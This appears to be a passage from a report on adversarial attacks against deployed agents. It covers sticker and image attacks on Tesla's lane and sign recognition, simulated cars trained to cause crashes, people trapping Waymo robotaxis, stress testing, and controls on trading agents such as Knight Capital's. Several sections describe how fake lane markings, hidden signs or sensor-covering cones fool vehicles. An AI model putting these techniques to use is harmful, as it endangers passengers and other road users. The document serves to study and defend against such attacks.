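The lab then tried to create false lane lines, since a network that recognizes damaged lines might also accept fake ones. Adding three small squares to a camera image was enough to make the network detect a lane. At an intersection, the lab placed small stickers that the car was meant to treat as a continuation of its lane, leading it to the wrong side of the road. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* summarizes the result as convincing the car to drive into oncoming traffic.

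The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* quotes Tesla's response that the researchers had changed the car's surroundings, for instance by placing tape on the road. A passer-by could do the same, so the attack is still realistic. The stronger reply is that a driver should step in when Autopilot makes a mistake, but this doesn't protect a car without a driver.

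Finding the attack required far more access than using it. The researchers had full control of the Autopilot computer, so they could feed it images and read the network's output. They still struggled to turn digital attacks into physical ones. Small digital changes to a camera image raised the car's estimate of the chance of rain from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers. Nobody can physically alter every pixel that a camera records, so they had to design a new pattern for a television screen in front of the car, and they tested each version on the car itself.

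### Thirty attacks on four cars

The Tencent work covered one manufacturer's system and used 2018 software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands popular in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a traffic sign. They didn't have the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers on two public models instead.

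Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed-limit signs, with one recognizing both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and stand-in. The researchers tested each combination three times, and in 28 of them the attack failed every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid a stop sign every time.

The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models other than those used to design them. But an attack that works half the time can easily fail three times in a row, so the study is stronger evidence about the average than about any single combination. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

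Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not by how the car drove. A missed sign may matter little if an attentive driver sees it anyway, but it could be much more serious in a car that relies on the system to stop.

### Why a sign is hard to hide

Because the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues looked for a difference between commercial cars and laboratory models. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that spot.

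This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognize the sign. Suppose there are five such moments, and the attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each. The chance that the sign stays hidden is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attacker who wants the car to recognize a false sign needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

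The effect is large even for an attacker who knows the network's weights. Wang and colleagues tested the three attacks outdoors against the laboratory models they were designed for. The table shows how often each attack hid a stop sign at different distances. The last column estimates how often each attack would keep the sign hidden from a car with this kind of memory.

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | Whole approach |
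|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| SIB | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

RP₂ nearly always hid the sign from more than 20 metres away but usually failed at close range. Its average success rate of 57% is therefore a poor guide to whether a car would miss the sign altogether.

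However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks on commercial cars failed. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the only car without memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' networks and the stand-in networks may have mattered more.

Lighting also limits these attacks because it changes the colours a camera records. Wang and colleagues kept the lighting nearly constant during their tests, so a sticker that worked every time in bright sunshine might fail at dusk.

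Extra sensors help against some attacks but not others. Radar can detect a vehicle that a printed pattern has hidden from the camera, but it can't read a stop sign or see painted lane lines. An up-to-date map can supply a missing stop sign or show that a lane runs the wrong way. It is less useful for temporary signs, which it may not include yet.

An unreliable attack can still be dangerous if many cars pass it. If a sticker hides a stop sign from 1% of cars and 1,000 cars pass in a day, about ten will miss the sign. Someone who wants to harm one particular car needs a much more reliable attack than someone who doesn't care which car crashes.

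### Perception attacks and trained policies

Neither Tencent's lane-marking test nor Wang and colleagues' sign tests attacked a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A misread sign can cause a crash whether the planner follows hand-written rules or a trained policy. Training the policy more carefully can't fully solve this, because no policy can respond to a sign that is missing from all the information it receives. The developer has to improve perception or give the planner another source of information, such as a map.

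The failure of most sticker attacks is also weak evidence that a trained policy would be safe. A policy can make a bad decision even when perception is accurate, as KataGo did with a correct view of the board, and testing sign recognition would not reveal such a flaw.

The choice of planner affects what happens after a perception error. Suppose a car loses sight of a motorcycle for half a second. An engineer can write a rule that the car must assume the motorcycle is still there, and another engineer can check it. A trained policy might learn to do the same, but its developers would have to test it with vehicles that disappear at different distances and speeds. If they trained it only on complete lists of vehicles, it might accelerate into the space where the motorcycle still is.

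When a system goes directly from camera images to actions, it is harder to separate its perception errors from its planning errors. Of the physical tests described here, only Pan and colleagues' attacked such a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and their robot had only three possible actions and drove in a small enclosure. A more informative experiment would put printed objects beside a closed track and measure how often they made a full-size car driving at normal speeds leave its lane, in different light.

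## Exploiting how a driving agent reacts to others

A driving agent can perceive its surroundings correctly and still be open to attack, because other people can predict what it will do. Researchers have trained simulated vehicles to use ordinary steering and braking to make driving agents fail. On public roads, people have stopped driverless taxis with their bodies or a few traffic cones.

### Training another car to cause a crash

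In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) put three cars at a T-junction in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two were victims, trained by reinforcement learning to drive straight across using images from a front camera. The third, the adversary, trained for 101 episodes against one victim, whose policy stayed fixed. The victims had trained for 610 episodes.

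The researchers tried two rewards for the adversary, both including points for progress and speed. The first added 5 points for a collision and 0.05 for leaving the road or lane, which produced a ramming adversary. The second left out the collision points and produced a swerving one. After testing each adversary, the researchers retrained the victims with it on the road.

The table shows error rates averaged over 50 test episodes. Sharif and Marijan measured errors within each episode, so a rate of 55% does not mean that the car crashed in 55% of episodes.

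| Test | Collisions with cars, victims 1 and 2 | Driving off the road or lane, victims 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0%, 0% | 9%, 28% |
| Ramming adversary | 19%, 10% | 16%, 38% |
| Ramming adversary, after retraining | 26%, 39% | 4%, 21% |
| Swerving adversary | 55%, 40% | 91%, 97% |
| Swerving adversary, after retraining | 8%, 7% | 4%, 17% |

The swerving adversary did more damage than the ramming one, although it was not rewarded for collisions. The victims hit each other as well as the adversary. Retraining the victims worked well against the swerving car, but retraining them against the ramming car made them collide with cars more often, although the first such collision came later. Sharif and Marijan think the victims could not learn to avoid a driver that was trying to hit them.

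The victims had never trained with a third car at the junction, so even a well-driven one might have confused them. A test with an ordinary third driver would have shown how much of the damage came from the adversary's training. The second reward also seems to count the adversary's own departures from its lane, which makes that adversary more like an erratic driver than an opponent searching for a weakness. The researchers tested the retrained victims only against the adversary they had trained with. KataGo's defences also held up against the adversaries they had trained with, but failed against adversaries that trained further.

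In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) chose a reward closer to what a malicious driver might want. On a simulated highway, their adversary gained 1 point if only the victim crashed, gained 0.5 if both crashed and lost 1 if only the adversary crashed. The victim had learned to drive among cars that followed hand-written rules. It received the positions and speeds of five nearby vehicles and could change lane, speed up or slow down.

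The adversary reduced the victim's reward. A new victim trained among adversaries earned more reward and lasted more steps, on average, over 100 runs. The paper gives no collision rates, so the size of the danger is hard to judge. The victim also earned points for driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, so part of the fall in reward could have come from slower driving.

### When a crash is the victim's fault

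If an adversary earns one point when the victim crashes alone and half a point when both cars crash, ramming can be its best strategy. Suppose a well-timed lane change makes the victim crash alone 40% of the time and otherwise has no effect. The lane change earns an average of 0.4 points, while driving straight into the victim earns 0.5 every time. An adversary that learned to ram would not reveal a weakness in how the victim reacts to other cars.

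A crash is evidence of a flaw in the victim only if a competent driver in the same position would have avoided it. Tseng and colleagues used a similar standard for Go. In driving, simple physics settles some of the cases. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres

to stop, plus another 13.9 metres if the driver takes one second to react, or about 28 metres in all. If the adversary suddenly blocks the lane 40 metres ahead and the victim hits it, the victim has failed. At 10 metres, nobody could have stopped in time. Between 14 and 28 metres, the verdict depends on how quickly one expects a computer to react.

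The mistake may also come several seconds before the crash. A careful driver who notices a car weaving will drop back and may never face the 10-metre case. A fair test would therefore replay the scene from well before the collision, with a competent reference driver in the victim's place. This test is still imperfect, because an adversary that responds to the victim may drive differently against the replacement.

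Srinivasan and colleagues include something like this in the victim's reward, which they describe as penalizing collisions that the victim could have avoided by slowing down or changing lane. However, their formula depends only on whether a collision happened, and they don't explain how the simulator decides that one was avoidable. A stricter design would reward the adversary only for crashes that the reference driver avoids.

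Exploitability isn't a sufficient measure here either, because it is used for games with a winner and a loser, and a driver who rams another car usually loses too. An attacker who only wants to delay the car can do so without causing a crash.

### The pedestrian's game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse a similar contest between a pedestrian trying to cross the road and an oncoming car, over which one yields.

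Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to the pedestrian, and being hit costs 1,000. If q is the chance that the car fails to yield, crossing is worth on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001q,

which is positive only if q is below 1 in 1,001. If one driver in 500 is too drunk or distracted to stop, crossing has an average value of about −1, so the pedestrian should wait. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, crossing is worth 0.99. The pedestrian can then step out in front of every such car, and the cars' good safety record is what makes this possible.

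In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian also yielded to a conventional car but crossed in front of a self-driving one, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. In his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he adds that cyclists would gain the same advantage, and that driverless cars might cut in front of one another because the other could be expected to brake. Manufacturers can't easily make their cars less cautious. Volvo and Google, for example, had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, according to the Maclean's article *the war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*.

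The advantage has limits. Even a car that always tries to yield can't stop within 10 metres at 50 km/h, so stepping out at that distance is dangerous. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that people also have to know which cars are driverless. These limits do little to protect a marked taxi waiting at a red light with an empty driver's seat. Someone can stand in front of it at very little risk and hold it there for as long as they like.

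### How people behave in front of a driverless car

An article in Scientific American on Millard-Ball's work predicted that local customs about who goes first would stop mattering once cars always yielded. This is difficult to test because experimenters can't put people in real danger, so many researchers use virtual reality. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may step into the road immediately if they expect the simulated car always to stop. In most of the studies it covers, the car therefore yielded only some of the time.

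In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times each. The vehicle's software treated each meeting as a series of short rounds in which both sides choose to go fast or slow. The vehicle's chance of slowing down rose as it and the pedestrian got closer, but always stayed below 100%. The aim was to make the threat of not yielding believable, so that pedestrians would sometimes give way. A vehicle that always yields may stop for one person after another and get nowhere, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

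The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but the experimenter kept the contests fairly even by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. The figure is therefore weak evidence of who would go first on a street.

The participants' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision is as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect people to treat a real collision as being as bad as a delay of millions of seconds. By the arithmetic above, someone who saves 1 second by crossing and considers a collision as bad as losing 3 should go whenever the chance of being hit is below one in four. The participants had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second and a person on board could cut the power at any time. Participants caused three emergency stops by deliberately testing that person. They told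 the researchers afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

This supports Millard-Ball's point that people act more aggressively when they trust the other side to stop. It doesn't show how many would do so in traffic, but at least one person has tried. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that in September 2026 a man was filmed hiding behind a pole and jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and he tried again. Nobody was hurt, but a Jeep appeared to get stuck behind the Cybercab before changing lanes to pass it.

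### Blocking and trapping robotaxis

Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a 2026 report for the *New York Times*, Erin Griffith describes an attack that January on Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco. A man crossed in front of their car, turned back, punched the windows and tried to lift the vehicle. He shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car stayed stopped because he was so close. After about six minutes, onlookers who were cheering him on drew him far enough away for the car to leave.

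The passengers were frightened but not physically injured. Similar things had happened to other riders. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a car and harassed its passenger, Amina Green, while the car waited for them to move. The following year, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car in Los Angeles and demanded that he open the doors. They gave up after about five minutes.

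A car already stopped at a red light is an even easier target. In January 2025, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded an empty Waymo at a light and wrecked it. The Los Angeles Times article *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025) reports a torn-off door and smashed windows, but no injuries.

The most violent of these attacks on a passenger happened in San Francisco at about 3:30 a.m. on May 9, 2026. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, relaying a *San Francisco Chronicle* report, says a man kept the Waymo carrying Sherman Watson from moving at a traffic light by grabbing its front bumper. He and a second man then took turns beating the windscreen with a stick-like object. Watson, in the front passenger seat, thought they would kill him. He was trapped for about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*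 (Barmann, 2026).

A traffic cone can stop a robotaxi by interfering with its sensors or by standing in its path. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing cones on their bonnets. Prosecutors accuse a man of covering a Waymo's sensors with a cone in July 2025, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. Covering the sensors is partly an observation attack because it interferes with what the car perceives. The car then makes a *safe stop*, the fallback for when it cannot proceed safely. A cone in the road works even if the car perceives it perfectly, because a car is supposed to stop for cones.

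In autumn 2026, a man in Denver trapped Waymo cars by parking in front of them and putting cones around them, then threw eggs at them. Waymo linked him to about 30 attacks. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* quotes one passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was more shocked than scared and felt safe inside. The main victim was the company, which had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning.

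A crowd can unintentionally have a similar effect. During San Francisco's July 4 celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes among large numbers of pedestrians and vehicles. Barmann reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Most of the people delayed were other road users. The incident suggests that an attacker who could gather a crowd might block much more than one car.

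None of these reports shows that the attackers exploited a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* says that Waymo's cars are "programmed" to stop near people, but journalists use that word loosely, and it could describe a hand-written rule, a trained network or both.

The engineers want the car to stop when a person is in front of it, so it doesn't matter here that a hand-written rule is easier to correct than a trained policy. Training the policy better would make the car stop more reliably, which would make it easier for people to hold up.

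### Whether law and cameras deter attackers

Millard-Ball suggested that cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or redesign their streets around pedestrians. If the car is certain to yield, a fine deters pedestrians only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting it exceeds what they gain by crossing. With a 1-in-100 chance of being fined, the fine has to be more than 100 times that gain.

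Driverless cars should raise that chance because they record what happens around them, but a recording doesn't always lead to a charge. In Denver, police had photos and video of the man who egged Waymo's robotaxis and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge him because he had caused no damage. By early December 2026, officials were still considering whether he had committed a crime, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

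San Francisco prosecutors, by contrast, charged the man accused of covering the sensors with four counts of vandalism, three for damage above $400. He allegedly caved in another car's windscreen while a passenger was inside. In both cities, the decision depended on damage to the car. The law offers less protection against someone who only traps the car, though being trapped may be what frightens a passenger most.

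Passengers may not be able to use the recordings either. Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on him, and the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo itself wanted to press charges.

Most people probably never try to trap a robotaxi. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, and the company calls attacks like the one on Fulop rare. That is some evidence that social norms still hold, but it doesn't measure the milder behaviour in Millard-Ball's model, since a pedestrian who makes a driverless car brake and then walks on is unlikely to appear in a police report.

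### Stopping for safety and getting away

A human taxi driver could have driven away from Fulop's attacker. Waymo's support staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and told the passengers they would be fine with the doors locked. The software doesn't let passengers take the wheel. In the May attack, remote staff noticed that the car wasn't moving and called the police, but refused Watson's request to move the car because it was blocked. The weakness lay partly in the company's instructions to its staff, so changing the driving policy alone would not have removed it.

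Staying put isn't always the worse choice. Sorman-Nilsson thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and he found the car's cameras reassuring. Green still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing service with a driver. Locked doors are a reasonable defence against people who shout or throw eggs, but a weaker one against two men breaking the windscreen.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to escape Fulop's attacker even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian. SFist notes that Waymo's cars have become somewhat more assertive over the years but are still very cautious around pedestrians, especially at crosswalks. Soni and Fox's approach would go further by making it uncertain whether the car will yield. They suggest that the car need not threaten a collision, since people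 also dislike a vehicle coming too close. However, a company would have to defend driving towards someone, and an attacker who is already hitting the car may not be put off by it coming close.

An automatic escape mode would create a different danger. If the software wrongly detected an attack on one trip in 100,000, 15 million trips a year would produce 150 false alarms. Each time, the car might try to drive away from someone doing nothing wrong, such as a police officer or a person knocking on the window to return a phone. Attackers could also fake a threat to make the car move when it shouldn't.

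Requiring remote staff to approve each escape would catch some of these mistakes. They could check the cameras for a clear way out and, if there was one, reverse the car slowly. This might have helped passengers with an attacker on only one side of the car, but it would have done little for Sorman-Nilsson, whose car was surrounded.

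## Tests and limits around an agent in use

A company that can't train every weakness out of an agent can still test it before use and limit its actions. Most limits are ordinary software, such as a maximum order size or a rule that makes a car brake, and they apply regardless of the policy's output.

### What a clean test record proves

If a driving agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all n randomly drawn test situations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. If the agent passes 3 million such tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one situation in a million.

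The same arithmetic makes road testing very slow. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Past miles also count in full only if nothing changes, so they count for less once a developer retrains the policy.

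The result applies only to situations drawn the same way as the tests, and attackers choose their own.

Gleave recommends attacking safety-critical policies as part of testing them. As in Go, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Gleave describes a simulated robot that learned to resist its adversary after retraining, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the robot by tripping it. A developer who reports a failed attack should say how long the adversary trained and what it could see and do.

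### Searching for likely crashes

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The method needs no knowledge of how the system works internally. One variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help a developer check whether an update has introduced new faults.

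Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car followed hand-written rules, and the trained policy was the one looking for crashes. It controlled how the pedestrians moved and what errors the car's sensors made. At each step without a crash, it received a reward of

−log(1 + M),

where M measures how far the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors departed from what the researchers considered normal. An episode that ended without a crash cost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The policy therefore had to cause a crash, and preferably one that required little unusual behaviour.

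Koren and colleagues found a crash in all three scenarios they tested. In one, a pedestrian walked steadily from the pavement into the road, and the car reacted too late because it ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road. They suggested making the car watch the area beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian for the other two crashes, which didn't show how to improve the car.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

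Koren and colleagues claim that their trained policy needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that an older search method used. Their results support this in two scenarios, but in the third the policy needed 43%. For these comparisons, they multiplied the older method's average step count by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in its results. Without that adjustment, the trained policy used about 43 times as many steps as the older method in the third scenario, although it found a more likely crash.

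A search for likely crashes can also miss deliberate attacks. Pedestrians rarely step into the road, step back and step out again, so the search's reward penalizes this movement, but anyone who wants to confuse a car can easily do it. To test for attacks, a developer could remove the penalty for unusual movements that a person can easily make, and count only crashes that a competent driver would have avoided.

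### Making rare crashes common

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, wanted to measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic without waiting for millions of uneventful trips. They trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time but make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments. To correct for the extra danger, they gave each crash a weight:

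crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's sequence of traffic in ordinary driving, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. If a particular cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary trips but once in ten tests, each crash it causes in testing counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to cause crashes. Most moments in traffic pose no danger and don't help the vehicles learn this, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the steps, and the vehicles learned to cause crashes, which they had failed to do when trained on all the data.

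On a simulated two-lane highway, measuring the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the trained traffic reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 940. The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two physical tracks, where it reacted to vehicles that existed only in its data. Measuring its crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. These figures leave out the computing needed to train the traffic.

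The method gives an accurate crash rate only for the ordinary driving on which the researchers based P. Before weighting, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one of every 300 simulated tests, compared with about one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. The weights are right for a developer who wants to predict accidents, but they don't account for an attacker, who can repeat the dangerous move on every trip.

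The one-in-300 rate doesn't measure the danger from an attacker either, because Feng and colleagues designed that traffic to make the estimate efficient rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. In a separate simulation, they rewarded eight surrounding vehicles only for making the car crash, and in one case three of them boxed it in. Few attackers could coordinate that many drivers. All these tests mainly varied road layouts and other vehicles' movements, so they provide little evidence about altered signs or bad weather.

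### Limits on a trading agent

An *order cap* rejects any order above a set size. If a trading agent normally buys 500 shares at a time, a cap of 1,000 would stop it from ordering 500,000 by mistake. The cap doesn't limit how many orders the agent sends, so the agent could still buy 500,000 shares in 1,000 orders of 500.

A *position cap* limits the number of shares the agent can hold. With a cap of 10,000 shares at $10 each, a 20% fall in price would cost at most $20,000. But an attacker may be able to make the agent repeatedly buy at a high price and sell at a low one. The agent's holdings return to zero each time, so it never reaches the cap.

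A *price band* prevents trades at prices too far from the recent price. US exchanges set bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pause trading in the share if its price stays at the edge of the band. Because the bands move with the average, they slow large price changes but still allow them, such as a 34% increase through ten successive rises of 3%. In August 2026, the SEC, the US securities regulator, approved temporary bands for overnight trading.

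A *loss limit* stops the agent after it has lost a set amount, usually in a single day. A *kill switch* cancels the agent's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Neither sells the shares the agent has already bought, so the firm can keep losing money after the agent stops.

Exchanges can also halt the whole market. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. These halts give people time to think during a crash, but they don't protect an agent that loses money while the index stays flat.

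### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in installing conventional software cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed on US exchanges. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had updated this program for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, and the update reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers.

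Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In the days before August 1, a technician failed to copy the update to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When customers' orders reached that server, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that it had finished. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

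Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff tried to fix it by removing the update from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but this control didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A cap on order size would probably not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff could see the account growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

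The crucial control Knight lacked was an automatic block on orders that exceeded its limits. It had no firm-wide limit that would stop new orders once it had committed too much money, and the account's $2 million limit couldn't stop orders either. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, and each extra minute cost Knight about $10 million. The SEC also found that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

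Knight had missed an earlier chance to review its controls. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when they trained it against one attack at a time.

Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013). The company neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

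An automatic limit would have worked even if nobody understood the cause. It would also stop large, rapid losses if an attacker had misled a trained policy. Unlike a software fault, however, an attacker can deliberately keep losses below the limit.

### Small losses and deliberate halts

Suppose an attacker makes an agent overpay by $20, as in the earlier spoofing example, 100 times a day. The agent loses $2,000 a day, well below a daily loss limit of $10,000. Over a year of 250 trading days, it loses $500,000 without reaching the limit.

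The firm may not notice this in its overall results. If the agent's daily profit typically varies by $20,000, it would take about 380 trading days, or a year and a half, to distinguish a $2,000 daily loss from bad luck. Grouping similar trades would work much better. If the result of each affected trade typically varies by $100, the average of 100 such trades varies by only $10, so a $20 loss per trade would stand out after about a day. The firm would have to know which trades to group, for instance all those that followed an unusually large bid.

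A lower loss limit would catch smaller attacks, but it would also stop the agent more often on ordinary bad days. An attacker who wants the agent stopped could exploit the lower limit.

For example, suppose a rival spends $12,000 on trades that push an agent to its loss limit. With the agent out of the market, the rival can charge an extra cent on each of the 2 million shares it trades that day. This earns it an extra $20,000, for a net gain of $8,000. The adversary that Ataiefard and Hemmati trained lost money on its own trades, but an attacker like this could recover such losses. The attacker would have to know roughly where the limit was, and other traders might take the agent's place before the attacker could profit.

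A firm can make it less attractive for an attacker to trigger the agent's loss limit on purpose by reducing the agent's order size as losses grow and stopping it completely only at a higher loss. The agent then stays in the market longer, but an attack can also do more damage before the agent stops. The right limits depend on whether the firm is more worried about losing money or about leaving the market.

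Market-wide halts have a similar problem. China introduced one in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had stopped trading on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. An attacker might move the price of a thinly traded share far enough to pause trading in it, though few could move an entire national market.

### What trading rules require

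In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force when Knight failed. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

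The rule also covers orders that brokers send for customers. If someone connects a language-model agent to a brokerage account, the agent's share orders must still pass the broker's checks. The broker's limits protect mainly against orders the customer can't pay for, so they may not stop an agent from making bad trades with the customer's own money.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, also describes reviews for potentially manipulative trading patterns. These reviews could catch an attacker even when the victim doesn't notice the attack.

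On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing two other rules on how share orders trade, with comments due by August 17 (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). The proposal would also amend Rule 15c3-5, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes this as a change to fit the removal of the other rules. It doesn't describe any plan to abolish the duty to control orders.

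The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets individual details of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The definition doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it includes trained policies. An accompanying regulation, RTS 6, requires investment firms to test their algorithms, limit the price and size of orders, monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch.

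RTS 6 also requires a control suited to failures like Knight's. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a staff member turns it back on. Because this control counts repetitions, it can catch a series of losses that are each too small to trigger a loss limit. An attacker could still spread the losses over several days, or deliberately trigger the control to shut the algorithm down.

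In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which explains how it expects national authorities to supervise firms that use algorithmic trading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 explicitly mentions artificial intelligence, but that ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments.

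Neither the US rule nor RTS 6 specifically requires a firm to train an adversary against its agent. RTS 6 requires firms to check that their systems can handle twice their recent peak number of messages. This is a useful test of capacity, but it doesn't show whether an agent can withstand an attack that may need only a few well-chosen orders.
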